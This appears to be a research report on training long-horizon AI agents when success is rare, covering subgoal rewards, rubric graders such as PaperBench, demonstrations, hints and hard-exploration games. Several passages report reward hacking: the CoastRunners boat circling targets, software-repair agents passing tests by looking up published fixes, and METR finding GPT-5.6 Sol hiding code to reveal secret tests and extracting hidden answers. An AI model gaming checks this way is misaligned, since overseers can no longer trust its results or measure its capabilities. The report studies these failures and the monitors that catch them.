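Wang, Gooding and colleagues tested subgoal rewards at Google DeepMind with a system called MiRA (*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro read a description of a web task and the opening page, then proposed the subgoals. In an earlier analysis, 42% to 49% of the agents' failures came from getting stuck midway, so there was partial progress to reward. After training, a 12-billion-parameter model completed 43.0% of 165 tasks, compared with 35.1% for the closest existing method on the same model and training budget. Without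 the part of MiRA that rewards progress, the success rate levelled off at about 35% during training.

The MiRA team also checked the link between the subgoals and final success, as the third test requires. Attempts that completed more subgoals were consistently more likely to succeed, and those that completed every subgoal succeeded 79% of the time. Only 60% of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, because the others took a different route or did something the checker missed. These attempts came from an agent that MiRA had already trained, so the link could be weaker for an agent just starting to train.

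MiRA is weaker evidence about tasks that rarely succeed, because the model already completed about 31% of the tasks before this training. MiRA also learned to estimate progress from successful attempts, which are scarce when a task rarely succeeds. Its bonuses omit the discount factor from the formula of Ng and colleagues, so the guarantee that bonuses leave the best policy unchanged doesn't hold. The team found that giving the bonuses too much weight lowered the success rate.

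Results are stronger in simpler environments. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write a list of subtasks for a simulated robot and a program that measured its progress. This measure served as the potential. On difficult tasks such as picking an object out of a hole, the robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. Measuring progress was easy because the simulator gave the program the exact positions of the robot and the objects, but no equivalent measurement exists for how close a researcher is to a new idea.

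*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes BEACON, a method that recognises milestones from changes in the environment, such as an agent picking up or heating an object, rather than asking a model for subgoals. On the longer tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of housework, a small model succeeded 0–2% of the time with basic prompting, 53.5% after GRPO and 92.9% after BEACON. During GRPO training, 39–47% of attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, so their progress earned no reward.

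GRPO went from almost nothing to 53.5% without subgoals, though, probably helped by practice on shorter tasks. "Long" here means the best solution takes more than seven actions. BEACON also assumes that how an agent reached a milestone hardly matters afterwards, which is reasonable for picking up a cup but much less so for the early design of a database.

The main evidence against relying on models is about how they judge progress. Agrawal and colleagues warn that models trained to score individual steps can be biased and badly calibrated, and that a policy can learn to exploit them. Fu and colleagues tried a judge that rewarded each segment for being logically correct, whether or not it brought the answer closer, so a policy could be rewarded for correct statements that didn't help solve the problem. On the shortest artificial problems, the policy trained this way solved 33%, about half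 as many as with a final reward alone.

Models were much better at finding subgoals when they were given a worked solution. In the same study, even a four-billion-parameter model recovered at least 97% of the true reasoning points from such solutions. So the remaining difficulty is choosing useful subgoals for an unsolved task and recognising real progress towards them.

A forecaster can test whether rewarded subgoals would help by studying easier tasks of the same kind, where some attempts succeed. If a model proposes subgoals before seeing a solution, and attempts that reach more of them succeed more often, similar subgoals may help with the harder task. The evidence is stronger if this correlation also holds for weak agents and for solutions that take an unexpected route. If all successful attempts on the easier tasks depend on an idea missing from the proposed subgoals, the forecaster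 should still treat finding that idea as a rare success.

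## Checking whether a grader can give partial credit

When nobody can name useful subgoals in advance, a trainer may still be able to tell a good failed attempt from a bad one. A partial-credit grader turns that judgement into a score, which gives GRPO something to compare when every attempt in a group has failed. The forecast depends partly on how much the grader costs and whether a policy gets closer to success as its scores rise.

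### What graders see and what they cost

| Grader | What it can see | What it costs | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tests passed | How the finished program behaves on the tested inputs | Usually little per attempt, once someone has written the tests | Misses anything that no test covers |
| Weighted rubric (a list of requirements) scored by a model | The files, logs and results that the trainer supplies | Expert time to write the rubric, then up to tens of dollars per attempt on long tasks | Many small items can outweigh the important one |
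| Learned critic, a model that predicts eventual success | The attempt so far, at every step | Extra memory and training, but little per score | Needs successes as well as failures to learn from |
| Agent that inspects the finished work | The work in use, including faults that appear only when it runs | A long run of its own for each attempt | May skip checks or excuse faults |

For software, the fraction of tests passed is the easiest partial-credit score to set up, and it would have given the near misses on MirrorCode most of the credit. Research rarely comes with such tests, so trainers have to score it another way.

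### Turning a failed replication into a score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 rubric items that a grader can pass or fail separately. An agent reads a paper and writes code to reproduce its results, without seeing the rubric or the original code. The evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh machine. This matters because a reward based on an agent's own summary can credit work the agent never did, a risk discussed in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

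Each rubric is a tree. The top item is the replication of the paper's main contributions, and the bottom items are narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Every item has a weight, and the score at each level is the weighted average of the items below it. Some items require code that looks correct, some require an experiment to have run, and others require a result that matches the paper. Matching the results would be enough to define success, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds of item so that scores would improve gradually.

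Suppose four attempts all fail to replicate a paper, but score 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% on its rubric. A pass-or-fail reward gives every attempt an advantage of 0. The rubric scores give advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6, so the update moves the policy towards the attempt that scored 40%.

The best agent in 2025 averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The Decoder reports a score of 93 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in 2026. The papers date from 2024, so newer models may have learned about them during pre-training.

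Each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the paper's original authors, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. A model could grade an attempt for about $66. Its F1 score against expert verdicts, which is lowered by both false passes and missed ones, was 0.83 out of 1. At that price, grading 16 attempts at one paper for each of 90 updates would cost about $95,000. A version that grades only the code costs about $10 per attempt, but o1's scores on it correlated weakly (0.48) with its full scores, so code that looks right is poor evidence that an experiment worked.

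Replication is harder in other sciences. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has 93 replication tasks in 12 research areas, many of which need specialised software to simulate things such as antennas or molecules. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59% of the rubric, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. Although Qwen3.8-Max scored high on machine learning papers, it averaged 47% here and fully reproduced about 5% of the tasks.

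There were 71 tasks that none of the ten set-ups fully reproduced. A pass-or-fail reward would have been zero for all 710 attempts at these tasks, but the rubric could still rank them.

### Training on rubric scores

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each of thousands of published papers. The model being trained received only the goal, and a frozen copy of the original model graded its plans using the rubric. Having the rubric made grading easier than planning, so the model could learn from a grader no more capable than itself.

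Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. A jury of leading models graded the plans for goals from medical papers and new preprints, and scores rose by a relative 12–22%.

In early runs, the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to mention each item, and model graders tend to give longer answers higher scores anyway. Goel and colleagues fixed this by limiting the length of the final plan but not the length of the model's thinking.

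The study is good evidence that rubric rewards can improve work in ways that people notice. But nobody carried out the plans, so it doesn't show that the research would have succeeded. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed partly because they responded badly to setbacks, and grading plans doesn't measure that.

Training can also improve how a model carries out research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Inherent Laboratories describes a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding model, GPT-5.5. Together, the two models replicated research better than GPT-5.5 did alone.

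### Eighty points without the result

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method reduces errors by a fifth. Its rubric gives 35 points for the code, 25 for running the experiments, 20 for the analysis and 20 for reproducing the reduction in errors. Attempt A scores 80, missing only the points for reproducing the reduction, because a subtle bug stops the method from working. Attempt B reproduces the reduction but has untidy code, skips one comparison and leaves out the analysis, so it scores 65. Two weaker attempts score 50 and 45.

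| Attempt | Reproduces the main result | Rubric score | Advantage | Score with a 100-point bonus for the result | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 80 | +1.46 | 80 | −0.10 |
| B | Yes | 65 | +0.37 | 165 | +1.66 |
| C | No | 50 | −0.73 | 50 | −0.73 |
| D | No | 45 | −1.10 | 45 | −0.83 |

With the plain rubric, A's advantage is four times that of the only attempt that worked. A large bonus for the main result corrects this. In groups where no attempt gets the result, the bonus changes nothing, so the partial credit remains. But the bonus can't make the result easier to get, and until an attempt gets it, training still favours attempts like A.

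Whether that helps depends on how often attempts like A lead to attempts like B. In *PaperBenchX*, 304 attempts earned at least 80% for both building the scientific model and running it, and 53 of them (17%) fully reproduced the paper. Of the other 626 attempts, 27 (4%) did. Attempts with high partial scores were therefore about four times as likely to succeed fully, but most of them still failed, usually when they had to show that their results supported the paper's claim.

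In the best-known case of partial credit going wrong, OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so the points looked like a reasonable measure of progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle through three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average and never finished the race.

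A rubric item usually gives points only once, so a policy can't collect them repeatedly. But it can still spend the whole attempt on easy items, as the boat did with its targets. This is a form of reward hacking even if the policy actually satisfies every item it gets points for.

### When the policy outgrows the grader

A grader that works at the start of training may stop working as the model improves. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues that a good reward has to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable reward is practical to use on every training attempt, a faithful one reflects what the user wanted, and a robust one stays accurate when the model learns to exploit the reward's weaknesses.

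Most graders meet only two of these requirements. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what users want. Model graders can be scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy may learn to exploit their mistakes. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to grade at scale.

The Qwen Team tried a different reward for each of four kinds of work:

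| Work | Source of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | Tests, plus a monitor that penalises shortcuts | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Web pages | A grader that clicks through the page in a browser | Score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday coding help | Engineers' replies to a coding assistant | 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% when training ignored the feedback |
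| Whole programs written from a description | An agent that inspects the program | Benchmark score of 23.5 after training on selected examples, compared with 21.6 for as many random ones |

Only the software repair result comes from reinforcement learning. The other results come from fine-tuning on past attempts that the graders had selected or labelled.

Before the team added the monitor, 28.6% of software repair attempts passed the tests by a detected shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. With the monitor, 0.6% did. In the run without it, the share of honest passes fell sharply late in training, but the pass rate stayed high and so hid the decline. The team also used the monitor to identify honest passes, so any shortcut it missed would have made the results look better than they were.

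In the software repair data, tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the request. Some tasks with a success rate of zero are therefore faulty, and a better model may not solve them either.

Inspecting whole programs was harder. The first version of the inspecting agent often read the code without running it, and later versions sometimes repaired a program before scoring it or excused its faults. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but an even longer list of rules reduced this to 59.6%. Training on the selected examples worked better than training on an equal number of random ones, but training on all 19,050 examples, about twice as many, gave a slightly higher score of 24.8.

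A grader can also be good at comparing models but poor at comparing attempts. For web pages, a rubric ranked eight models much as people did, but it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. This matters for GRPO, which learns by comparing attempts.

The Qwen Team concludes from this work that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, and that trainers have to keep improving the grader too. During the software repair training, for example, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The evidence supports this conclusion for tests and model graders, which only approximate what people want. It is less convincing for exact checks, because a checker like Lean will reject a faulty proof however capable the policy becomes, as long as people have stated the theorem correctly.

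Reward hacking also distorts the measurements that forecasters use. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
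|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that difference alone would move a forecast by more than 16 months.

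### Critics that learn from successes

A learned critic estimates the chance of success at every step, so it can help with credit assignment as well as scoring. For example, if an action raises the estimate from 10% to 35%, the trainer can give that action +0.25 credit, even if the attempt later fails.

Ordinary critics, which predict future reward, are bad at giving partial credit on long tasks. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested them by pausing attempts, sampling several possible next actions and running each to the end several times. Far from the end of an attempt, the critics were little better than chance at identifying the better of two actions. The paper's method, SCALE, adds a separate prediction of eventual success and gives that prediction less weight when it has been unreliable. On five sets of agent tasks, SCALE beat the other methods in most settings,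 by up to 4.1 percentage points.

Another approach, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), works backward from successful attempts. The trainer tells the model how an attempt ended, then measures the probability the model assigns to each earlier action given that ending. Actions more likely than the attempt's average get more credit. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this method raised the success rate from 66.1% under GRPO to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld.

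Like VinePPO on the large star puzzle, both methods give no useful credit if every attempt fails. SCALE's critic learns to predict failure at every step, and the hindsight method multiplies each action's credit by a final reward of zero. A critic trained on easier tasks might recognise progress on a harder one, but its estimates would be least reliable in situations that had never led to success.

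### When partial credit adds little

Partial credit may hardly matter once a policy succeeds some of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. A trip plan succeeds only if it follows every common-sense rule and meets all the traveller's requirements, such as the budget.

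One reward gave credit only for complete success. A second also gave credit for satisfying all the rules in either group, and the most detailed reward added credit for the share of rules satisfied. A staged reward started as the most detailed version and ended by giving credit only for complete success. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Model parameters | Before reinforcement learning | Success only | Whole groups of rules | Detailed | Staged |
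|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

Rewarding only success was never the best choice, but it came within about three points of the best at every model size. Success was already no longer rare for these models, because learning from 1,198 successful plans written by a stronger model had raised their success rates from 0–0.1% to 7–20%.

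Training with the detailed reward also lowered the largest model's average score on seven sets of factual questions, from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7% after. With the reward for whole groups of rules, the model scored 42.9%. If a forecast relies on transfer to a harder task, a very detailed grader could therefore reduce that transfer.

Partial credit didn't remove the need for easier practice tasks either. When Wu and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model only on hard trips, using the staged reward, it succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% when they trained it on the same number of trips of mixed difficulty.

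### Testing a grader before relying on it

A forecaster can test a proposed grader on existing attempts before anyone pays for training.

1. **Find some true successes.** Collect a few hundred attempts, including some at easier versions of the task if the real one never succeeds. Decide which attempts succeeded without using the grader, by rerunning the work from scratch or asking an expert.

2. **Compare them with the grader's scores.** A few successes can be enough. If 200 attempts contain four successes and all four are among the 20 highest scores, chance alone would produce that result about once in 13,000 times. If the successes are scattered through the ranking, training on the scores may not produce more of them. The comparison should also hold within each task, because a grader can appear accurate just by giving higher scores on easy tasks.

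3. **Read the failures with the highest scores.** If they all lack the same essential result, that result needs a larger bonus. If they earned points through a shortcut, the trainer has to block it. Some of the grader's other verdicts deserve a second look too. The developers of *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing machine learning claims, reread cases in which the grader had accepted that something outside the agent's control blocked the work. Only three out of ten were genuine, so they removed that verdict from the rubric.

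4. **Train briefly and repeat the test on new attempts.** The old attempts can't reveal shortcuts that the policy has only just learned. If the grader's scores and the true successes rise together, the forecaster can raise the estimated success rate. If only the scores rise, the estimate should stay where it was before training.

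## Checking whether demonstrations exist and help

A demonstration can show the policy what a success looks like, which a grader can't do even though it can rank failed attempts. Trainers can use a demonstration in three ways.

| Use | What the trainer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to imitate it | Usually many records that include the actions taken | The model also copies mistakes and detours |
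| Start practice from states along it | As little as one record, and a way to restore saved states | Many environments can't go back to an earlier state |
| Give part of it as a hint, then withdraw the hint | A solution the model can understand and build on | The model may succeed only when it has the hint |

### Starting near the end

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent on the game by starting its practice close to the goal. To reach the first key, a player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. An agent that acts at random earns a reward about once every half a million steps. The procedure was:

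1. Record one good game, saving the game's state along the way.
2. Start the agent near the end of the recording and train it on the game's score with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Once at least 20% of attempts match or beat the recorded player's score from that point on, move the start slightly earlier.
4. Repeat until the agent can play from the beginning.

To learn to reach the first key, the agent starts in front of it and needs a single jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder, and then in front of the skull. Each time, it has already learned most of the remaining actions and only has to find a few new ones. A 20% success rate would also suit GRPO, since 97% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both passes and failures.

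Salimans and Chen measured how much the moving start speeds up learning on a toy problem in which an agent walks along a cliff and one wrong step ends the attempt. The number of steps needed to learn a path of length N grows in proportion to 2^N without a demonstration and to N² with the moving start. For a path of 20 steps, 2^N is about a million and N² is 400.

Salimans and Chen's agent learned Montezuma's Revenge from a recording of about 15 minutes of play by novices, who used a tool to rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration and 41,098 for the best earlier method. It collected more diamonds than the recorded player and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. A demonstration used this way doesn't have to be perfect, and the agent can surpass it.

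Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, so Salimans and Chen couldn't repeat it to see how consistent the result was. When they made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. They also failed to find settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall, two other Atari games.

The method also requires restoring the game to a saved state. Irpan (2018) points out in *Go Explore* that Go-Explore, another system for these games, had the same requirement because it used the same procedure.

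A software project can meet this requirement if the trainer saves the code, data and running programs, but training would still be slow. Suppose a demonstration takes 72 hours and the trainer moves the starting point back from the end three hours at a time. If each of the 24 starting points needs ten updates, and every update requires new attempts to finish first, training takes 9,000 hours, or just over a year. The demonstration removes most of the search, but the later attempts are almost as long as the whole project.

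### The same method for language agents

In November 2026, Du, Liu and colleagues adapted this method to language models in *Depth Before Breadth*, aiming to fix two weaknesses. As the starting point moves earlier, a single verdict has to cover more actions, which makes credit assignment harder. The agent also practises mostly in situations close to the demonstration, so it may not cope with others.

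The method credits the opening of an attempt separately from the rest. The agent plays eight short openings from the current starting point, then makes two tries at finishing the task from each different situation they reach. An opening gets credit if the tries from the situation it reached succeed more often than average. The method compares each try only with the other one from the same situation.

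For example, suppose three openings each reach an endpoint, and two completions start from each endpoint. Both completions succeed from the first, one succeeds from the second and neither succeeds from the third. The average success rate is 50%, so the openings get advantages of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. At the second endpoint, the successful completion gets +1 and the failed one gets −1.

Once the agent can solve most training tasks from the beginning, it keeps starting there and practises with longer and longer openings of its own. This takes it into situations the demonstrations don't contain.

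Du and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and WebShop, the simulated housework and shopping tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 80.2% of WebShop tasks, and a model with seven billion parameters succeeded on 96.1% and 82.6%. For the smaller model on WebShop, moving the start backward gave 68.8% by itself. Adding practice from the real beginning raised this to 74.7%, and giving separate credit for openings and completions raised it to 80.2%.

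These tasks are much shorter than a multi-day project. Du and colleagues capped attempts at 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. An agent that replicates research papers, described below, averaged 733 turns in about nine hours. At that pace, a project that ran continuously for three days would take about 6,000 turns, or 120 times the ALFWorld limit.

### Reusing an agent's own successes

An agent can also learn from its own successes. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes SPEAR, a method that saves an agent's better attempts and trains the agent on them again. SPEAR drops a saved attempt once its reward is no longer higher than the agent's typical recent reward.

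An agent that replays a few early successes too heavily stops trying other approaches, so SPEAR gives saved attempts little weight at first and more later. It also starts with a bonus for using tools, then phases it out so that the agent doesn't make unnecessary tool calls.

The table compares success rates for the same two base models. The first SPEAR row reports results for SPEAR added to plain GRPO, and the second for SPEAR added to the strongest training method Qin and colleagues tried.

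| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 14.8% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| Demonstrations (Du and colleagues) | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| GRPO with SPEAR | 88.9% | 85.2% | 77.5% | 84.6% |
| Strongest method with SPEAR | 93.2% | 94.7% | 81.1% | 85.7% |

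SPEAR did about as well without outside demonstrations as with them, and slightly better in three of the four columns. The untrained models already succeeded 4–15% of the time, so they could produce their own examples. These benchmarks can't show whether a demonstration lets a model learn a task it otherwise never succeeds at.

When success is very rare, the trainer still has to run many attempts before SPEAR has a successful one to save. SPEAR can then use that first success in several updates, which makes it more valuable. But a single success may be partly luck. Qin and colleagues warn that when tools are unreliable, the final reward can't be used to tell a good attempt from a lucky one.

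### Giving part of the solution as a hint

In *POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration), Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested hints on mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. As a hint, they showed the model the beginning of a written solution and told it to continue from there. The model trained only on its own continuation, not on the hint.

Qu and colleagues tried hints of several lengths and kept the shortest that let the original model succeed at least once. If none did, they used an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution. They included the hint in only half of the practice on hard problems, so the model also had to learn to solve them without it.

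The table shows results on the hard problems without hints.

| Training | Average success rate | At least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating the hint plus the model's own successful continuation | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% |
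| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Qu and colleagues chose problems on which the original model had always failed, but it occasionally succeeded when they tested it again. Ordinary training could build on those rare successes, and it produced most of the gain in average success rate. Hints added only about two percentage points to that average, but they raised the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts by almost ten points.

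Hints mattered much more when the training set also contained easy problems. Without hints, adding 1,000 easy problems cut the average success rate on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%, because training kept improving the model on problems where it already earned rewards. This is evidence against assuming that training on just any easier tasks will help with harder ones. In a smaller test with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one slowed it considerably. Prakash and Buvanesh's easier star puzzles were all closely related to the hard one, which may be why adding them helped.

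The model also has to connect the hint to what it can do alone. When Qu and colleagues told a model not to repeat or revisit any part of the hint, it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them. They think going back over the early steps normally helps the model learn to reach the same point by itself.

Qu and colleagues expect that some harder problems require knowledge the model doesn't have, so giving it a partial solution as a hint may not be enough. They also tested only mathematics, where an attempt is a single piece of text. In a multi-day project, the hint might be a half-finished program or the first week of an expert's notes, and the model would still need days to finish each attempt.

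### Imitating long research attempts

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about long demonstrations. The researchers trained a 106-billion-parameter model to replicate research papers. They collected thousands of attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and kept those that scored well on automatically written rubrics.

The records were too long for the model to read at once, so Liu and colleagues split them into overlapping pieces and began each one with the task and the paper-reading stage. After imitating these records, the model worked for 8.9 hours on average instead of 1.5, and took 733 turns instead of 115.

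| Stage | Average PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Before imitating the long records | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 55.9% |
| After reinforcement learning with a two-hour limit | 57.3% |
| After raising the limit to four hours | 58.7% |
| After raising the limit to six hours | 62.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the teacher | 69.8% |

Imitation accounted for almost three-quarters of the improvement. Full attempts could take more than 12 hours, which Liu and colleagues considered too long for reinforcement learning, so they stopped attempts early and had another model grade the unfinished work. They could do this because PaperBench gives partial credit.

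The student scored below its teacher on average but beat it on eight of the 20 papers, so a teacher's score doesn't limit the student's on every task. The reinforcement learning stage helped only slightly with other kinds of work, raising the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 62.8% and on a set of security tasks from 5.0% to 7.7%.

KLong shows that imitation can teach a model to keep working productively for hours. It is weaker evidence that imitation helps when success is rare, because the model already scored 38.6% and an incomplete replication can still earn points.

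Imitation helped KLong a great deal but harmed the model in the POPE experiments. A likely reason is that the two models imitated different kinds of demonstrations. KLong's model learned from another model's whole working process, including the commands it ran and how it responded to the results. The model in the POPE experiments imitated polished mathematics solutions, written in a style quite different from its own reasoning. A forecaster who is told that demonstrations exist for a task should therefore check whether they record the work or only the result.

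### Where long demonstrations could come from

Code repositories are the largest obvious source of demonstrations, but they mostly contain finished code. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding by Reconstruction* that repositories leave out the planning, debugging and revision behind that code. They had a language model invent the missing process for about 300,000 repositories. Training on these invented records instead of the raw code raised average scores on tests of long documents by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

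Zeng and colleagues replaced whatever code the simulated programmer wrote with the real final code to keep the invented records accurate. Each file comes out right the first time, so the records contain few real mistakes and repairs. An agent on a long project needs to learn how to repair mistakes, because its success rate depends heavily on the share it repairs.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) has a more promising way to work backward from a known result. It starts with a developer's fix for a software fault and lists the facts that someone would have to discover before writing it. A model then works on the fault without seeing the fix, while a separate process steers it towards those facts and rejects steps that rely on information the model hasn't found yet. Models trained on 1,800 records made this way solved up to 10.8 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than models trained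 on ordinary successful attempts. However, these tasks are single repairs, and the method needs a finished fix to start from.

Companies are also collecting records of people at work. Meta is installing software on US employees' computers to capture clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, according to *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026). A spokesperson quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* said the purpose was to teach models everyday computer use, such as clicking buttons and navigating menus. Weeks of these recordings could still capture the false starts in a long project, though not what the person was thinking.

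OpenAI has asked contractors to share real work from past and current jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says contractors provide the original request and the finished product. These are useful for creating tasks and graders, but, like a code repository, they don't show the steps in between.

If demonstrations are missing, developers could pay experts to record whole projects. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) gives a rough idea of pay, although those freelancers write simulated work tasks rather than record long projects. At these rates, a 120-hour project would cost $6,000 to $60,000.

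A recording can be cheaper than waiting for the model's first success. If an attempt costs $100, a $6,000 recording is cheaper when fewer than one attempt in 60 succeeds, and a $60,000 recording is cheaper when fewer than one in 600 does. A single recording may be enough to provide hints or to let the model start practicing from near the end of the task. Imitation on KLong's scale needs thousands of recordings, and even 1,000 would cost $6 million to $60 million and take about 60 person-years of expert work.

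Another constraint is whether the environment can be restored to an earlier state. A trainer can copy a program and its files, but can't undo a week of growth in a cell culture or make customers forget an email. Where restoring is possible, the agent may be able to do it itself. In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) train agents to leave a dead end by rewinding the environment while keeping what they learned there. This could reduce the need for demonstrations in software, but it doesn't help in most laboratories.

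Researchers can't demonstrate how to reach a result that nobody has found. They can show a model how they invented earlier training methods or proved earlier theorems, and some of their habits may transfer. But they can't start the model's practice near the end of an undiscovered proof or give it the first page as a hint.

### Records from stronger models

A stronger model might be able to supply the missing demonstrations cheaply. *Activity Frames* (2026) cites costs of about $0.28 and $0.55 per record for two systems that generate examples of computer use. In *WorkFactory* (2026), the model GLM-5.3 provided examples for smaller models from more than 110,000 professional tasks.

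Demonstrations from stronger models work well for a developer that is behind the leaders. Once a leading model can complete a kind of project even occasionally, its successes can become training data for weaker models, as happened with KLong. A forecast for those weaker models can then put less weight on how rarely they succeed on their own, provided their developers can get the records of the leading model's successes.

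Getting demonstrations from a stronger model doesn't help much with the tasks that the strongest model can't do either, though demonstrations would be most useful there. *WorkFactory* drops a task if no attempt at it wins a judge's comparison of two agents' finished work. In the software data examined in *From Patches to Trajectories*, one teacher model produced no passing fix for 65% of the faults and another produced none for 70%, so the usual method gave no training examples for those faults.

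A leading developer can make its own demonstrations. If attempts are cheap enough, it can run thousands and keep the rare success. It can also improve failed attempts. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes a method that replaces weak steps in a model's past attempts, producing combinations of good steps that the model could have found but rarely would. Both options require that the model can already do every step. If a project needs an idea that neither the model nor any recorded expert has had, the developer still has to find the first success by search or wait until transfer from other tasks makes success more likely.

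## How long hard-exploration games took to solve

When a model never succeeds at a task and nobody has a demonstration, a forecaster must estimate how long the first success might take. Video games offer well-documented examples because researchers worked for years on a few games where early agents scored almost nothing.

The table gives dates for five tasks. Game-specific help means facts about the particular game, its source code or records of people playing it.

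| Task | Became a benchmark | First reward | Human-level score | Success without game-specific help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2013 | Possible from the start, even with random play | 2018 for an average player, 2019 for an expert | 2019 for the first level (disputed) |
| Pitfall | 2013 | 2019 with game knowledge, 2020 without (disputed) | 2019 with game knowledge, 2020 without | 2020 |
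| Skiing | 2013 | Every attempt gets a score | 2020 | 2020 |
| NetHack | 2020 | Points from the start, but no win by a language model until 2026 | No agreed standard | None known |
| Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft | 2019 | 2021, with any method allowed | No agreed standard | 2023 |

### Montezuma's Revenge

The main difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge was getting much further than the first room. Random play occasionally earns the first reward by finding a key. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that an agent acting at random also leaves the first room once every few million steps.

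The next table shows how scores rose. A frame is one image of the game, and the original console showed 60 per second. An average player scores 4,753, an expert scores about 34,900, and the human record is about 1.2 million.

| Date | Method | Average score | Frames of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Deep Q-network | Close to 0 | 200 million |
| June 2016 | Count-based bonuses | 3,700 (6,600 in the best run) | 100 million for the best run |
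| October 2018 | Random network distillation | 8,152 | 2 billion |
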